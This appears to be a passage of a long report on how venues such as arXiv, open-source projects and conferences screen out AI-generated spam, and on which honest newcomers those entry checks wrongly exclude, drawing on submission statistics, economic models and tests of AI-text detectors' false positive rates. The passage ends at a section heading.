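# Who is shut out when venues defend against machine-generated spam

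## Machine-made submissions and the checks that venues put up

Many institutions accept work from people they have never met. A scientist can post a paper to a preprint server, a website that publishes research before peer review. A programmer can propose a change to software that strangers maintain, and a citizen can file a comment with a public office. Magazines, academic conferences and online forums also depend on outsiders. All of these are *venues*, meaning places that accept submissions or participation from outsiders.

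Language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request, have made it very easy to send venues material that nobody has checked. People call the worst of it "AI slop". Venues have responded with entry checks, which are any rules or tests that a person or a submission must pass before the venue considers it, from a puzzle on a sign-up page to a demand for a passport. These checks stop some spam, but they also stop some honest people. Newcomers are the most likely to be wrongly stopped. A newcomer here is an honest person with no record at the venue, no contact inside it, and little to show except the submission itself.

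### Seconds to send, hours to read

Ashley Wolf, who directs open-source programmes at the code-hosting site GitHub, writes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that a person can now generate a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) in seconds, but reviewing it takes no less work than before. Her example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Each AI-generated report took hours to validate, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026.

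Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe this as an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. One software team in the online discussions they analysed had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. Assuming a careful review takes half an hour, which is low for many changes, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews before writing any code. Better tools may shorten each review, but as long as a human has to check part of every contribution, the total time still grows with the number of contributions.

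Language models have also made bad work harder to spot. Data & Society, a research organisation, describes arXiv moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face fluent prose with little substance. Clumsy writing used to be a rough sign of weak work, but an empty paper with good grammar and a full set of citations takes careful reading to catch. Language models have therefore made papers harder to review, even as they have made them easier to submit.

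Even a perfect spam filter would remove only part of the load. Baltes and colleagues note that by October 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was reporting that invented security flaws had largely disappeared from his queue. Accurate AI-assisted reports, which such a filter would let through, kept coming in high volume and were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

### How large the flood is

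*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

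Submissions to machine-learning conferences have jumped similarly. *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on peer review in the field, reports that ICML, one of the largest, received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, a record at the time. ICLR, also a machine-learning conference, looks set to receive more than 60,000 for its 2027 meeting, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

The best figures for software are estimates by the people who read the submissions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and modify. Maintainers run the projects and decide which changes to accept. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors.

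None of these numbers is the base rate, the share of submissions that are machine-made spam. arXiv's totals include good papers that researchers wrote faster with AI's help. The Linux Foundation question combines "low quality" with "AI-generated", although a patch can be either one without the other. Most maintainers in the same survey also said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, so some of the extra volume presumably comes from the people that open venues hoped to attract.

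Some evidence also goes against the flood story. paulgp, the author of a Substack newsletter, found that growth in economics working papers had sped up much less than a deluge would imply, and that machine-learning papers grew 18% a year in 2024–2026, the same as in 2022–2024. That rate compounds to about 39% over two years, which is hard to reconcile with a near doubling at arXiv as a whole. Timing may explain part of the gap, since arXiv first passed 30,000 submissions a month only in March 2026. In software, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the pull requests maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May 2026, though the count also falls when maintainers get tired of flagging. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, suggested in November that the worst of its patch flood may be over, according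 to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Volumes are probably well above those of two years ago nearly everywhere, and probably nobody knows the spam share precisely.

### The venues' side

Venues have few people to read submissions, and many of them are unpaid. arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, that a relatively small proportion of authors send in large numbers of low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. He added that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. This is a serious argument for entry checks, because a venue without them also shuts out honest people by delaying their papers.

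Some reviewers have left or cut back. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-time reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code, gave up reviewing outside the areas he maintains, saying he lacked the bandwidth (TechPowerUp, *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*). He estimated that about half of what he sees, if not more, is slop (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). One maintainer interviewed for *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) said that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. Another had blocked contributors for the first time in the project's ten years. Among academic reviewers, a respondent in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) similarly planned to refuse reviews in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating.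 These are individual accounts, and the people who feel worst may be the most likely to speak up, but there are enough accounts from different places to take seriously.

The pressure also changes whom reviewers want to help. Andrew Lamb helps maintain several open-source data projects, and some of their contributors have opened more than ten pull requests in a day. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he says he used to put new contributors first, because the projects needed the labour and teaching people was an investment in the community. He now plans to give his time to people who use the software. His review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that anybody learns from the exchange.

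*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* argues that the problem is how conferences organise review, and that they should change how they judge papers instead of limiting who may submit.

### What the checks demand of a person

The checks fall into six families, and each demands something different.

Content detection judges the submission itself, so authors have no extra step to take, but their work has to look human to the software or person judging it. An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors have relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and treated low values as a sign of machine writing. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to pick out suspect papers, according to CERN Courier. Often a person makes the judgment instead. Vanderose found that maintainers closed or marked most of the flagged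 pull requests without giving a reason, and that the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

A CAPTCHA tries to tell people from bots, either with a puzzle or with a test that runs unseen in the background of a web page. To pass, a person has to perceive and solve the puzzle, or have a browser and habits that look ordinary to the software. People can do less about network blocking, in which a site turns away connections from internet addresses it associates with bots. The block affects everyone who shares such an address.

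Identity checks require a document such as a passport, often with a photograph of the holder's face to compare with it. Proof of personhood requires only evidence that an account belongs to one real, unique human, ideally without revealing which one. Venues use both against the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many people by opening many accounts.

Account rules depend on a person's standing, such as the age of their account, their past work at the venue or an institutional email address. Vouching is stricter because an established member must sponsor the newcomer. arXiv calls this endorsement and has required it of new authors since January 2026. In software, Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch project lets maintainers block anyone a trusted person hasn't vouched for.

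A submission fee requires the sender to have money and a way to pay online. A cap limits how many pieces one person may send. For example, arXiv allows two a month, and ICLR 2027 allows 20 papers per author. Caps hardly affect a newcomer with a single paper, but another ICLR rule does, by limiting authors who have never published at a major venue.

The last type of check is closed submissions, where the venue stops taking outside work. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the open-source projects tldraw and Flue refuse pull requests from external contributors, and that their maintainers prefer to have their own AI agents write the changes. GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests, but concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect well-meaning first-time contributors.

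### Refusal, deterrence and delay

Collateral exclusion happens when a check meant to stop spam keeps out honest people. It takes three forms, some much easier to count than others.

Refusal means that the venue wrongly rejects an honest person or submission. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of genuine human cases that a check wrongly flags or refuses. Refusals leave records, such as the rejected text, a date and perhaps a reason, so a researcher with access can in principle look for mistakes. But somebody also has to establish who wrote the text, and the closures without a reason that Vanderose found help little with that.

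Delay means that an honest submission gets in late. Timestamps record the delay, but they do not separate the part that a check causes from the part that the flood of submissions would have caused anyway. The days or weeks that Dietterich mentions come from the flood, and a good check might shorten them.

Deterrence happens when an honest person sees or hears about the check and never tries. It is the hardest form of exclusion to count because it leaves no record, such as a rejected file or a timestamp. Indirect signs are ambiguous. If a new check cuts a forum's first posts from 1,000 a month to 600, the missing 400 may all be from spammers, or 300 may be from spammers and 100 from students. The forum's logs would look the same in both cases.

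Surveys give only limited evidence of who is shut out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of programmers whose pull requests had not been accepted, in which about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. The researchers could find these programmers because they had submitted something, but a survey like this misses people who read the rules and left without submitting.

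The venue may not notice the loss either, because a project could lose nearly half its contributors with almost no change in its output. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Pinto and colleagues of popular GitHub projects, where casual contributors made up 48.98% of all contributors and wrote 1.73% of the commits (recorded changes to the code).

Being kept off a preprint server may now harm an author more than it once did. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that a growing share of the preprint citations in long-established journals go to papers that no journal has published, so a preprint can now be the only version of a work that others build on. The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson observes in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in some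 fields having a complete paper on arXiv is a mark of status. An author whom arXiv excludes loses this way of being cited and, in those fields, the status as well.

### Four newcomers

The same check can be trivial for one honest person and impassable for another. Four invented people, all honest, make this easier to see.

An independent researcher with a sound paper but no colleagues in the field can solve a CAPTCHA in seconds and could pay a modest fee. A vouching requirement shuts her out because she knows nobody who could sponsor her.

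Content detection is a problem for a writer who composed an essay himself and used AI only to correct his English. If a venue requires authors to disclose AI use, he may be refused for answering honestly, while others keep quiet. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention their AI use.

A blind person who uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, cannot solve a picture puzzle. If her mobile connection shares its internet address with many other customers, network blocking may turn her away before any puzzle loads because of something another customer did.

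A student who has no payment card or passport can't pay even a one-dollar fee or pass an identity check that accepts only passports. Vouching might be the easiest check for him if one of his teachers is already a member of the venue, though it is the check that shuts out independent researchers.

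## Theory: when an entry check helps or hurts honest newcomers

Members of online communities often treat strangers worse than they treat each other, for example by checking their work more closely or making them wait. Economists worked out in the 1990s that this can be reasonable because people can easily change names online, even if almost every stranger is honest.

### Why honest strangers pay dues

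Friedman and Resnick's economics paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999, published in a journal in 2001) models a community whose members meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other person loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fixed share of the members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everybody can look up what a name has done, but not who is behind it.

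If people can't change names, honesty is easy to sustain. Members cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except a person who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in the next, so cheating is rarely worthwhile.

Free names break this arrangement, because a member can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. In theory, the community could prevent this by threatening that a single act of cheating will make everybody cheat from then on. But in a large community somebody will eventually cheat by mistake or because they enjoy doing harm, and cooperation then ends for everyone.

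A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" survives mistakes. Newcomers must cooperate with established members, who may cheat them in some rounds. The dues have to be just heavy enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name. Suppose that a tenth of the members leave after each round, the community is large and mistakes are rare. A cheat gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being around for the next round, as a newcomer. If established members collect dues in that round, the cheat earns 2 less than an established member would on meeting an established member, and 1 less on meeting another newcomer, whom an established member could have exploited. The average loss is 1.9. Members therefore have to collect dues in about 58% of rounds, since 0.9 × 1.9 × 0.58 is roughly 1.

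The same dues apply to genuine newcomers, although they have done nothing wrong. With these numbers, their first round is worth slightly less than zero on average, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. The community as a whole loses about 5% of the possible gains. This rises to about 11% if a fifth of the members leave each round, so suspicion does the most harm in places with many new arrivals.

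Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable convention does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Established members have to be better off than newcomers, or a good name would not be worth keeping, and the most efficient way to create that gap is to take something from the newcomers. Their examples from the early internet are mild. eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and when people traded playing cards by mail, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

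The model explains why a venue may distrust newcomers without being prejudiced against them. It fits machine-made spam less well, because entry requirements only deter people who find them burdensome. Waiting three months to post a paper is a burden for an honest student, while a spammer can open a hundred accounts and let them all age at once.

### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy in which an intermediary issues each person only one name per community. People may still use ordinary names, but everyone distrusts those, so honest people have a reason to take the issued one.

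The intermediary does not need to learn which name belongs to whom. In the paper's analogy, the applicant puts a letter with the chosen name into an envelope, together with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so the applicant has a signed name that the intermediary has never seen. Software can do the same with encryption. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without an entry fee. The scheme is an early design for what people now call proof of personhood.

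However, the intermediary has to know who the real people are, so the scheme assumes that everybody starts with some proof of their true identity. The student without a passport may not have any.

In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 workshop paper, Douceur showed that doing without a trusted authority is very hard. He considered computers that know each other only through messages, and asked how one of them could tell whether two names belong to two different machines. Without an authority, the computer can either test the names itself or rely on names it has already accepted.

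A test has to be something that one machine could not do for two names at once, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. If a website sets a puzzle that a cheap phone can just solve in the time allowed, somebody with a machine a thousand times as powerful can pass as a thousand people. A harder puzzle would reduce that number, but it would also lock out the phone's owner. Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment, which a venue that accepts sign-ups all year can't arrange. Otherwise, an attacker can solve one puzzle after another and open as many accounts as they like.

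Vouching has a similar weakness. If a venue admits anyone three members sponsor, three dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of invented people. One attacker with three member accounts can do the same.

Douceur was considering systems that store copies of data on several machines, where one attacker posing as all of them could do real damage. A preprint server can tolerate a few fake accounts, so puzzles and vouching may still help it slow spam, but they don't establish that each account belongs to a different person. A venue that needs to establish this has to rely on another organization's records, such as a government's passports, a phone company's customers or a university's email addresses. Honest people who are missing from those records are then shut out.

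### When a cost sorts people

Many checks impose a burden in the hope that only serious people will bear it, without trying to find out who somebody is. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory behind this in 1973. An observer can learn something about people from whether they take a burdensome action, if that action is worth taking for one kind of person and not for another.

Whether an entry check deters someone depends on how its burden compares with what they expect to gain. A $5 submission fee would stop a spammer who expects to earn ten cents from each submission, and it would hardly bother a researcher with a grant. But it would not stop someone who expects $50 from each fake report, and it would stop a student with a good paper and no payment card. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling the volume of AI output, describes a fee on high-volume submitters who expect gains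 like that $50 as a tax on volume rather than a limit. People also adapt to fees. After the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for patents with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

Differences in wealth make a flat fee worse. In Friedman and Resnick's example of a fee that replaces dues, money matters a hundred times more to poor members than to rich ones. Membership is worth 10 over a lifetime, and cheating once gains 1. By the model's arithmetic, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop rich members from cheating and paying again for a new name, but no poor member will pay more than 10. A fee of 10 would keep the poor members, but paying it again would cost a rich cheat the equivalent of only 0.1, so no single fee works for both groups.

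*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper on reviewing in machine learning, likewise argues that at conferences a low fee deters nobody and a high one excludes researchers whose institutions won't pay. It proposes that authors instead submit papers using points they earn by reviewing. This is fairer to researchers without money, but newcomers who haven't been asked to review would start with no points.

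Fees become even more exclusive when manuscripts are easier to produce, according to Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. In his model, each author has several manuscripts and submits those worth more to them than the fee. The journal sets the fee so that it receives two manuscripts per author on average. Suppose that half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to any fee as the rest, perhaps because no institution pays it for them. When everybody has four manuscripts, his formulas give 2.4 submissions each from the less sensitive half and 1.6 from the others. When everybody has twelve, the journal has to raise the fee to keep its workload the same. The less sensitive half then submit four each, and the others submit nothing.

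A cap of two manuscripts per author would give the journal the same workload without excluding anyone. The manuscripts would also be slightly better on average (0.88 against 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1), because each author would send only their best. The total exclusion in this example depends on Lawford's assumption that a manuscript's value has a maximum. Without it, the more sensitive authors would submit less but not stop entirely. And if all authors were equally sensitive to the fee, it would select slightly better manuscripts than the cap. The bigger problem with caps is that they only work if each author has one account, so a venue that relies on a cap may end up asking for identity documents, which would leave the student without a passport no better off.

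Effort requirements can exclude people just as fees can. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies an institution, such as a lender, that raises its threshold because it knows applicants will adjust their applications to pass. The paper defines social burden as the average cost that people who deserve to pass must bear to do so. It proves that any gain in accuracy from raising the threshold this way also increases the burden. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and when it does, the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

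This proof assumes that the less qualified people are, the harder it is for them to look qualified. Language models have probably made this assumption false for writing. A person with nothing to say can now produce fluent prose with less effort than a careful second-language writer needs for one honest page. A venue that responds by demanding better prose burdens honest writers and may not stop much spam.

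### What cheap cover letters did to hiring

Job applications are a good place to see what happens when writing takes much less effort, because employers' choices show how much they trust what applicants write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications, and compares those from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

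A language model graded how well each proposal fitted the job, using nine questions such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Five of the questions concerned tailoring and counted double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same person scored zero on those five. The measure of effort was the time between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals highly. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between proposals) raised a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Freelancers who spent more time on a proposal got higher scores and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers were right to pay attention to the proposals.

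From March 2024, the same difference was worth only $14.85, and a good proposal no longer predicted a good result. The website had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Proposals written with this tool scored lower if they took longer.

Galdin and Silbert's headline results come from a simulation, in which they estimated a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals from it. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and employers came out about even because lower prices made up for weaker work. The other things employers could see, such as a freelancer's reputation on the site, were a poor replacement for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The 19% and 14% are estimates of what would happen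 if written proposals lost all their value and everything else stayed fixed. In the real market, proposals kept some of their value.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) provide more worrying evidence for newcomers in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, which analyses 5.8 million job applications on the same website from January to September 2023. After the AI tool arrived, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, based on past work there, rose by 22%. Employers seem to have paid less attention to what applicants wrote and more to what they had already done, which Cui and colleagues suggest may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in total hiring or wages, so any jobs that newcomers lost probably went to people with a record.

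AI also helped some people who used to be held back by written applications. In the same data, the workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly found that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but this did not get them more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

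Venues that receive papers or code are in a similar position to these employers. Even an unknown author could once offer good writing as evidence of quality. Now that good writing takes little effort to produce, a hurried reviewer will probably look at the author's name and record instead, which does not help a newcomer.

### An open door also excludes

On Freelancer.com, people also lost out without being barred from applying. Between the two periods Galdin and Silbert compared, average applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, but an application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes.

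A simple example shows how an entry check can help. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 genuine submissions and 9,000 machine-made ones, and its reviewers have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, each genuine submission has a 10% chance of being read.

If the venue adds a check that stops 95% of the machine-made submissions and wrongly stops 15% of the genuine ones, 450 machine-made and 850 genuine submissions remain. Reviewers can read 77% of these 1,300, so a genuine submission has about a 65% chance of being read (85% × 77%). The check turns away 150 honest people, but reviewers now read about 650 genuine submissions instead of about 100.

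The benefit of a check depends on the number of machine-made submissions. If the same venue received only 100 of them, its reviewers could read 91% of the genuine submissions without a check, but only 85% with one. With these error rates, the check starts to help honest people on average at about 180 machine-made submissions. A check that made sense during a flood of spam can therefore do net harm after the flood has passed.

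Some people lose even when the average improves. In the flood of 9,000, the check helps anyone it wrongly stops less than 87% of the time, but the blind woman who cannot solve a picture puzzle sees her chance fall from 10% to zero.

Random choice is a simplification. Good reviewers can discard some spam at a glance, which makes having no entry check better than it looks here, but they may also read the names they recognise first, which makes it worse for newcomers. Many venues also let the queue grow instead of leaving submissions unread, so honest people wait longer. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, treats waiting at economics journals as part of the price of review, along with the fee. On this view, a journal that abolishes its fee may end up with a longer queue. He also points out that rejected papers move on to the next journal, so a fee only saves reviewers' time overall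 if authors stop sooner or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

### Who receives the false flags

The 15% in the queue example is an average, which can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 7,000 genuine writers submit work to a venue that uses an AI-text detector. A tenth of them write in a style that resembles machine text, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of this group and 0.5% of everybody else. That makes 35 false flags among the 700 and about 32 among the other 6,300, so a tenth of the writers receive slightly more than half of the false flags. The overall false positive rate is 0.95%, so the company selling the detector could truthfully advertise an error rate below 1%. Measuring how large such gaps are in real detectors requires controlled tests.

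A venue also needs to know how likely it is that a flagged submission is machine-made. This probability, the detector's precision, depends heavily on the base rate of machine-made submissions. The table assumes a check that catches 95% of machine-made submissions.

| Share of submissions that are machine-made | Precision if the check wrongly flags 1% of genuine work | Precision if it wrongly flags 15% |
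|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 30% | 98% | 73% |
| 10% | 91% | 41% |
| 1% | 49% | 6% |

When nine in ten submissions are spam, nearly everything that even a crude check flags is spam. But when only one in a hundred is spam, about half of the submissions flagged by a check with a 1% false positive rate are honest, even if it catches all the spam. So if a check drives spammers away, a larger share of the people it still flags will be honest. Moderators who learned to trust the check when spam was common may not notice. Most venues don't know what share of their submissions is spam.

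Small errors also add up for people who submit often. With a 1% false positive rate, an honest person who submits 20 pieces has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^20). This matters a lot if the venue bans people after one flag. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across submissions, which is doubtful if they come from a person's writing style. In the example of the 7,000 writers, the chance over 20 submissions is about 64% for someone in the 5% group and about 10% for everyone else.

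### People who never try

The numbers in the queue and detector examples are invented, as are the costs and benefits in the economic models. Researchers can replace some of them with measurements, for example by running a detector on texts known to be written by people or timing how long people take to solve a puzzle. Such measurements leave out the people whom a check deters, which can make the check look better than it is.

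Suppose the check in the queue example also discourages 200 of the 1,000 genuine people, who read the rules and leave. Of the 800 who remain, 680 pass, along with the same 450 machine-made submissions. Reviewers can now read 88% of what gets through, including about 600 genuine submissions. An honest person who submits has a 75% chance of being read, up from 65%. The venue's records, which cover only people who submit, would show honest people doing better, although reviewers were reading about 50 fewer genuine submissions.

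## Controlled tests of AI-text detectors on human writing

The most direct way to measure how often a detector flags honest writers is to run it on texts that people certainly wrote without AI, usually ones older than ChatGPT. The share of these texts that it flags is its false positive rate.

### Seven detectors and 91 essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

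The proposed cause was perplexity. To calculate it, a program feeds a text to a language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ). If every token had a probability of one in twelve, the perplexity would be 12, as if the model had been choosing among twelve equally likely tokens each time.

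Language models tend to write with probable words, so their text has low perplexity. Text by people who know fewer English words and keep to common phrases also has low perplexity. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) later measured both sets of essays with a newer language model in *Different Time, Different Language*. Their averages correspond to perplexities of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

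The two groups in the comparison differed in age, country and writing task as well as first language, so part of the gap may come from how people write exam essays. The texts were short, which gives a detector little evidence. With only 88 American essays, one wrongly flagged essay changes the false positive rate by more than a percentage point, so the test could not distinguish a detector with a 1% false positive rate from one with a 0.1% rate. The test covered only detectors from early 2023.

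### Czech essays, and the English ones again

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by foreign students who had studied the language for at least two years and 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. This time the non-native essays had higher perplexity. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but mistakes make it less so, because a language model gives a misspelt word a low probability. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so students made mistakes whose effect outweighed that of the small vocabulary. Among the non-native students, those with better Czech wrote more predictable essays.

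The researchers then tested three detectors and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers. Their own two detectors did badly on everyone's writing. One, which relies on word frequencies, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, which were certainly written by humans. The other, a neural network, at first seemed biased because it flagged 48% of the non-native speakers' essays and 28% of the native speakers' essays. But the native speakers' files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character, which apparently made the network more likely to classify the essays as human. After the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the network flagged about 58% of the native speakers' essays.

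The third detector, a commercial product called Plagramme, provides better evidence. It flagged 2 of 100 non-native essays and 1 of 100 native ones. Among essays by advanced writers, 29 from each group, it flagged no non-native essays and one native essay. These samples are too small to show whether one group's rate is twice the other's, but they rule out a gap close to the one found in 2023.

Plagramme did much worse on the original English essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but Plagramme's makers may have seen these essays before, since they have been a well-known test set for years. Perplexity had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores, so it does not explain the remaining gap and is probably an outdated explanation for this detector. The Czech result shows that the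 English bias does not automatically carry over to other languages, but the bias in English remains.

### Larger tests of open detectors

Commercial detectors charge for access and keep their methods secret. Open detectors are free to download, so researchers can run them on far more text.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on a collection that includes about 4,000 essays by American school students who were still learning English and 4,000 by students who were not. The essays came from the same kind of writing assessment, so the two groups are more alike than those compared in 2023. Basu, Zhang and Raheja work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. The paper reports recall instead of false positive rates, and one passage describes low recall as a risk that a detector will take human text for AI. On that reading, the best detector, Desklib, wrongly flagged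 23% of the English learners' essays and 15% of the others, and the other three detectors also did worse on the learners. Desklib flagged 19% of essays by students with disabilities and 16% of those by students without. However, another passage treats the same kind of measure as success at finding AI text. If the recall figures mean that, they are not evidence of false flags.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, held the writer constant by comparing documents before and after editing. Non-native speakers had sent the 135,389 documents, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, to the English-editing company Wordvice, where one of the three researchers works. Each was paired with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. The company forbids its editors to rewrite text with AI, and 104,752 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated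 every AI flag on those pairs as false.

The 13 detectors gave very different results on the same human-written documents. Four that rely on simple statistics about word probabilities wrongly flagged between 99.8% and 100% of them as AI-generated. Two others flagged 88% and 93%, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged less than 1%.

Editing lowered the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. An author who pays for professional editing is therefore less likely to be wrongly flagged by MAGE but more likely to be wrongly flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, and most venues do not tell authors which detector they use.

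Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results can't show whether non-native writers fare worse than native ones. They also had no AI-written manuscripts, so the four detectors that flagged almost nothing may rarely flag AI-written text either.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say they have been falsely accused of using AI, and attribute this to their formal or formulaic writing. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested the idea on 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different user. The posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums where people also tell long personal stories. The study used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2, an early language model.

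The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because it flagged short posts more often and the autism forums had shorter posts, Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per thousand posts. Perplexity does not explain this gap either, as it was slightly higher in the autism forums.

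The gap is statistically significant but small, and nobody checked which posters were autistic. Autistic people also post in general forums, and relatives post in the autism ones, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. But the forums may also differ in other ways that the detector picks up, and AI may have written a few of the newer posts. The detector is seven years old, so the study does not show how current commercial products would treat autistic writers, but it is a reason to test those products on them.

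### Admissions essays and the "mixed" label

The best test of current commercial detectors uses applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. They ran the essays through two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which classify texts as "human", "AI" or "mixed". GPTZero also gives a confidence level.

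The false positive rates come from the 2020 to 2022 applications, because the 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay.

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
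| Pangram, "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

An admissions office that rejected only applicants whose essays were labeled "AI" would have wrongly rejected fewer than one applicant in a hundred in most years. If it had also rejected those whose essays were labeled "mixed", the rate would have been roughly one in twenty to one in eight, with the same software and essays. The venue's choice of which labels to act on therefore matters more here than its choice of detector.

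Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate. GPTZero's maker gave the researchers free access.

### Why the results disagree

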